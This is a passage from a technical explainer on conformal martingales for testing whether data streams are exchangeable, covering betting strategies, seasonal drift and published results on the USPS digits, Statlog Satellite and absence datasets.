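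Ranking each patient only against patients from the same month of earlier years solves this. The mean p-value is then 0.5 in an ordinary winter and 0.36 in the bad one. However, the hospital learns nothing about a month until it has data from that month in an earlier year, and each group has only a twelfth of the patients. A fixed reference sample collected in summer would be the worst choice, because the mean p-value would drop to 0.08 every winter.

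### Bets for a moving target

The best bet changes as a drift progresses. For the steady rise with no earlier data, the best linear stake is about 0.5 for patient 10 and reaches its maximum of 2 before patient 50. A bettor who keeps the early stake bets far too little later, and one who starts with the late stake loses capital while the signal is weak.

The early p-values also give little indication of the drift's direction. Over the first ten patients, their expected average is only 0.02 below 0.5, while chance moves the average by about 0.09. By a rough calculation, a bettor who commits to a direction based on these ten p-values will choose wrongly about 42% of the time. Waiting for 30 patients reduces this to about 13%.

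Even a bet that starts out correct can become wrong if the drift reverses. Suppose the mean residual rises for 100 patients and then falls at the same rate. For the first 41 patients of the decline, new residuals still tend to be higher than past ones, so a bet on small p-values keeps winning. After that, p-values tend to be large and the same bet loses.

Bets that can change direction therefore suit drift best. According to *Online martingale exchangeability tests for a deployed classifier*, in the manual for the Python conformal prediction library MAPIE, the library's jumper tests for too many small p-values and reacts mainly to one-sided departures. Its plug-in alternative estimates the density of the p-values and reacts to more kinds of change, but needs a warm-up period.

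Learned bets should also be based on recent p-values. In 2021 experiments, Eliades and Papadopoulos shortened the memory of their histogram from 5,000 p-values to 1,000, partly so that it would adapt faster after a change. A memory of 1,000 would still be much too long for the rise and fall above, which is over within 200 patients, but a shorter one makes the estimated density noisier. The restarted bets of Bhattacharyya and Ramdas and of Liu and colleagues do not require choosing a memory length, because the newest bets have no losses from an earlier direction.

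## Non-random order in data assumed to be stationary

The hospital expects its patients to change with the seasons, but researchers usually assume that the records in a benchmark dataset are independent draws from one distribution, so their order in the file carries no information. Researchers can test this assumption by running a conformal martingale on the file from top to bottom, as if the records were arriving one at a time.

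### Digits, satellite images and absences

Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman ran this test on the US Postal Service digits in the 2003 work that introduced conformal martingales. One of their martingales multiplied its starting wealth by more than 10<sup>18</sup>. The early martingales used bets from the power family:

$$f(p) = \kappa\,p^{\kappa-1}, \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1$$

With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value near 1 halves it. The score was the ratio of the same-label distance to the different-label distance. According to Vovk's review, averaging the wealth over all values of κ gives a final wealth of 2.18 × 10<sup>10</sup>. The "more elaborate bet" that reached 4.71 × 10<sup>18</sup> comes from the 2005 textbook by Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer. It switches between values of κ and sometimes does not bet.

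The file consists of 7,291 training images followed by 2,007 test images, and the join between them explains part of the growth. When Vovk split the evidence into a label part and a class part, the class part began to grow only in the test images. He mentions that new handwriting habits and new scanning equipment could change how the digits look. The training images are not in random order either, since Vovk judges in the review that retraining a classifier would already have been desirable after about 2,400 images. A changing mix of digits is enough to explain the growth before the join.

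Power bets increase the martingale only when p-values are small. Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues (2012), in *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line*, describe a stream whose p-values would cluster near 1. The observations are ideal shapes distorted by noise that fades over time, so each new shape looks more typical than the earlier ones. Their plug-in method therefore fits a smooth density to the past p-values and uses it as the next bet. They prove that if the p-values settle into a stable distribution and the fitted density converges to that distribution's density, the martingale's long-run growth rate is at least as high as with any fixed bet.

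They compared this plug-in bettor with the average of power bets on two datasets, the digits and Statlog Satellite. Statlog Satellite has 6,435 records, each describing a 3 × 3 block of pixels in four spectral bands and labelled with the class of the central pixel. On the satellite data, the average of power bets ended at 560 and the plug-in bettor at 1.8 × 10<sup>17</sup>.

Fedorova (2014), in *Conformal Prediction and Testing under On-line Compression Models*, added a third bettor, who averages over all step functions with $k$ equal steps. After $n$ p-values, of which $m_i$ fell in step $i$, the wealth is

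$$k^n\,\frac{m_1!\,m_2!\cdots m_k!}{k(k+1)\cdots(k+n-1)}$$

With two steps and ten p-values, the wealth is 93 if all ten fall in the same half of [0, 1] and 0.37 if they split evenly. The table gives the wealth of all three bettors on the data in their original order.

| Data | Average of power bets | Plug-in | Step functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, final wealth | 6.9 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 1.4 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 2.3 × 10<sup>5</sup> |
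| Satellite, after 1,000 records | 0.013 | 4.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> |
| Satellite, highest wealth | 2.3 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 7.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 1.8 × 10<sup>51</sup> |
| Satellite, final wealth | 3.0 × 10<sup>2</sup> | 8.0 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 2.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> |

On the digits, the flexible bettors are at a disadvantage because they have to learn a shape that the power family already fits well. On the satellite data, the p-values have a second peak where the power bets lose wealth. After 1,000 satellite records, the power bets alone gave no evidence of a problem. All three bettors later lost much of their satellite gains, but Ville's inequality applies to the highest wealth as well as the final wealth, so the highest still counts as evidence.

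Fedorova chose the number of steps (3 for the digits, 10 for the satellite data) by trying every value up to 30 and keeping the best. Dividing the martingale values by 30 to allow for that choice leaves about 7,700 for the digits and 8 × 10<sup>28</sup> for the satellite data. Neither work explains why the order of the satellite data was non-random.

The evidence is weaker in the 740 absence records from a Brazilian courier company that Vovk tested in his review. He treated disciplinary failure as the label and compared records by age, education and number of children. The p-values tended towards 1. A martingale betting with a ten-bin histogram ended at 100.50, barely above Jeffreys's threshold for decisive evidence. A variant with two more attributes, a different score and 20 bins ended at 3,447. No version gave any evidence before about the 650th record. Since Vovk picked the attributes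 by judgement and tried several settings, 100.50 is weaker evidence than it would be from a test fixed in advance.

### What shuffling controls for

In each of these studies, the researchers shuffled the records and reran the same procedure. The martingales then ended at 0.03 or less. Shuffling keeps every record and label, so only the order can explain the difference.

Shuffling also exposes faulty procedures, because a score that treats the newest observation differently from the others makes wealth grow on shuffled data too. Vovk describes a subtle fault of this kind that can arise with the tangent distance. He also used this distance to compare the digits, as a more sophisticated alternative to the ordinary distance between pixels. In common implementations, the tangent distance from image A to image B can differ from the distance from B to A. Efficient code for the ratio score assumes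 the two are equal, and when they aren't, the p-values are no longer guaranteed to be valid. Vovk therefore averaged the two distances.

One shuffled run is a weak check, since a martingale usually loses money on random data even if its bets are slightly unfair. A stronger check runs the martingale on 999 shuffles of the data. If the original order is random, it is equivalent to one more shuffle, so the chance that it gives the highest final wealth of all 1,000 runs is at most 1 in 1,000. This holds even if the bets are unfair. But the check needs the whole dataset in advance, and it cannot produce a significance level below 0.001.

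### Order without a shift

The digits and the absence records could fail the test because their distribution changed, but order can also matter when the distribution never changes. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the first value is 0 or 1, and the values alternate from then on. Each observation, taken alone, is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the stream is strictly stationary, meaning that any two stretches of the same length have the same distribution. It is still far from exchangeable, because each value determines the next.

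Suppose the data alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and each value is its own score. If $k$ of the first $n$ values are 1s, a new 1 gets a p-value uniformly distributed between 0 and $k/n$, and a new 0 gets one uniformly distributed between $k/n$ and 1. Once the stream is long, $k/n$ is close to one half, so the p-values alternate between the lower and upper halves of the interval from 0 to 1, and their histogram is flat.

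A bettor who uses the same bet every time therefore breaks even at best, just as on random data. Learning the histogram doesn't help either. The formula for step functions depends only on the counts, so with two steps and 20 p-values split ten and ten, the wealth is 0.27 in any order.

A bettor who looks at the previous p-value does far better. If that p-value was below one half, the next should be above one half, and vice versa. Staking everything on this prediction doubles the wealth each time and turns 1 into 1,048,576 after 20 bets. Staking 99% on it and 1% on the other half is safer, because a wrong guess then loses 98% of the wealth instead of all of it, and 20 correct bets still give about 860,000.

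These figures assume that betting starts late in the stream, because $k/n$ is not yet close to one half near the beginning. The third value, a 0, has a p-value between 1/3 and 1, so with probability 1/4 it falls below 1/2 and is mistaken for a 1. When this happens, the bettor loses two bets in a row. After 1,000 observations, the chance of any such mistake in the next 20 bets is about 1%.

A bettor who expects exact alternation can avoid the problem by moving the dividing line to $k/n$. Starting from the first observation, the wealth after 20 values is then

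$$\frac{20!}{10!\,10!} = 184{,}756$$

This is also the most a fair bet can average on this sequence, because exchangeability makes all 184,756 arrangements of ten 0s and ten 1s equally likely.

Vovk uses bets of this kind to prove that, on binary data, conformal martingales in principle lose little compared with an ideal test. If a set of sequences of length $N$ has probability at most ε under every exchangeable distribution, then some conformal martingale reaches a wealth of at least $1/(N\varepsilon)$ on every sequence in the set. With $N$ = 10,000 and ε of one in a million, the guaranteed wealth is 100, while an ideal test could reach a million. Vovk calls the accuracy of such results "far from meaningful in practice".

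### How much evidence ordinary bets collect

In *Conformal testing in a binary model situation*, Vovk (2021) simulated 5,000 values with a 10% chance of a 1, followed by 5,000 with a 40% chance. As a benchmark, he divided the probability of the data under this process by their probability under independent draws with a constant chance of a 1. The ratio is 7.6 × 10<sup>268</sup> if the constant chance is chosen to fit the data best after seeing them, and 3.1 × 10<sup>269</sup> if it is fixed in advance at 25%. The table compares three conformal martingales with the larger figure.

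| Bettor | Final wealth | Share of the benchmark's logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Jumper | 4.7 × 10<sup>94</sup> | 35% |
| Sleeper/Stayer | 2.8 × 10<sup>197</sup> | 73% |
| Sleeper/Drifter | 4.6 × 10<sup>257</sup> | 96% |

The ranking follows from the distribution of the p-values. Immediately after the change, 40% of them fall below 0.1. The best bet multiplies the wealth by 4 in that range and by 0.67 elsewhere, which gains about 0.31 in log wealth per observation, compared with about 0.09 for the linear bet. Sleeper/Stayer starts with its wealth uninvested and, at every step, spreads a small share of what remains over two-level bets that then stay fixed. Sleeper/Drifter does the same but moves the boundary between the two levels as new values join the reference sample and 1s become less unusual.

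The more elaborate betting strategies need enough data to make up for splitting their capital among many accounts. With only 100 values before the change and 1,000 after it, the Simple Jumper did better relative to the other two, and all the martingales eventually began to lose the capital they had gained.

Binary data also make the random tie-breaking matter. On one fixed dataset, a martingale designed for this change produced final values that varied so much with the random numbers that their upper quartile was about 1,000 times the lower quartile. Averaging over many tie-breaking runs makes the result more stable, but the average is no longer a martingale. Vovk simulated streams without a change and kept those in which the average wealth was at least 1 after four observations. In those streams, the fifth observation raised it by a mean of 0.45%. The control of shuffling the data and comparing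 final values would not reveal this, because the expected final wealth is still 1.

To study dependence between neighbouring values, *Conformal testing* uses streams of 0s and 1s in which each value repeats the previous one with probability 0.9 or 0.6. The Simple Jumper performs poorly in both cases because its linear bets respond to a lasting tendency towards high or low p-values, and here that tendency keeps reversing. A betting strategy that estimates how many 1s have appeared and tracks whether the last value was a 1 comes very close to the benchmarks.

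The simpler rule, which checks only whether the previous p-value was below one half, usually does worse. It does worst when dependence is strong and the stream is short, because the share of 1s can then be far from one half and the rule often misidentifies a value. With a repeat probability of 0.9, one such error in the middle of a run replaces two multipliers of 1.8 with two of 0.2, which leaves the martingale 81 times smaller than it would otherwise be.

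Both studies give the bettor a score that suits the data perfectly. For images there is no comparable benchmark, and *An optimality property of the Bayes-Kelly algorithm* (2024) notes that theoretical results on efficiency exist only for toy binary situations. The 10<sup>18</sup> reached on the digits is therefore a lower bound on the evidence in their order. That bound was low, since one of Vovk's later combinations of scores reached 5.16 × 10<sup>43</sup>.

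### Reading a large value on a benchmark

A wealth of 10<sup>18</sup> from a procedure fixed in advance leaves almost no doubt that the records are not in random order, since the chance of reaching it on exchangeable data is at most 10<sup>−18</sup>. But wealth does not measure how far the order is from random, because it also depends on the length of the stream. Under the mild dependence in which each value repeats the previous one with probability 0.6, the best possible bettor typically has a wealth of about 7 after 100 observations and about 10<sup>87</sup> after 10,000.

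The value also does not identify the cause, since a join between two collections, a changing mix of labels and a resemblance between neighbours can all produce it. For example, the digits come from zip codes, so neighbouring images may share a writer. Vovk also applied Bartels's ratio test to the digits, which compares the rank of each score with the rank of the next, and obtained a p-value of 2.7 × 10<sup>−11</sup>. This test cannot separate the causes either, because neighbouring scores are alike both when neighbours share a writer and when the whole distribution moves slowly.

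Shuffling the data only within blocks of 100 consecutive records could help distinguish a distribution shift from short-range dependence, because it destroys most of the resemblance between neighbours but preserves any slower change. If the martingale's wealth stays high after this shuffle, a shift is the likelier explanation, and if it falls sharply, the evidence probably came from short-range dependence.

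The cause of the non-random order determines what researchers can safely do with the dataset. If they shuffle the digits before splitting them, the training and test images are exchangeable and prediction sets keep their coverage, but the measured error is for a mixture of both collections. If they keep the official split, the error is for images that differ from the training images, and a conformal predictor calibrated on the training part has no coverage guarantee on the test part. If neighbouring images resemble each other, shuffling can put images by the same writer in both the training and test sets. The test error may then underestimate the error on new writers.
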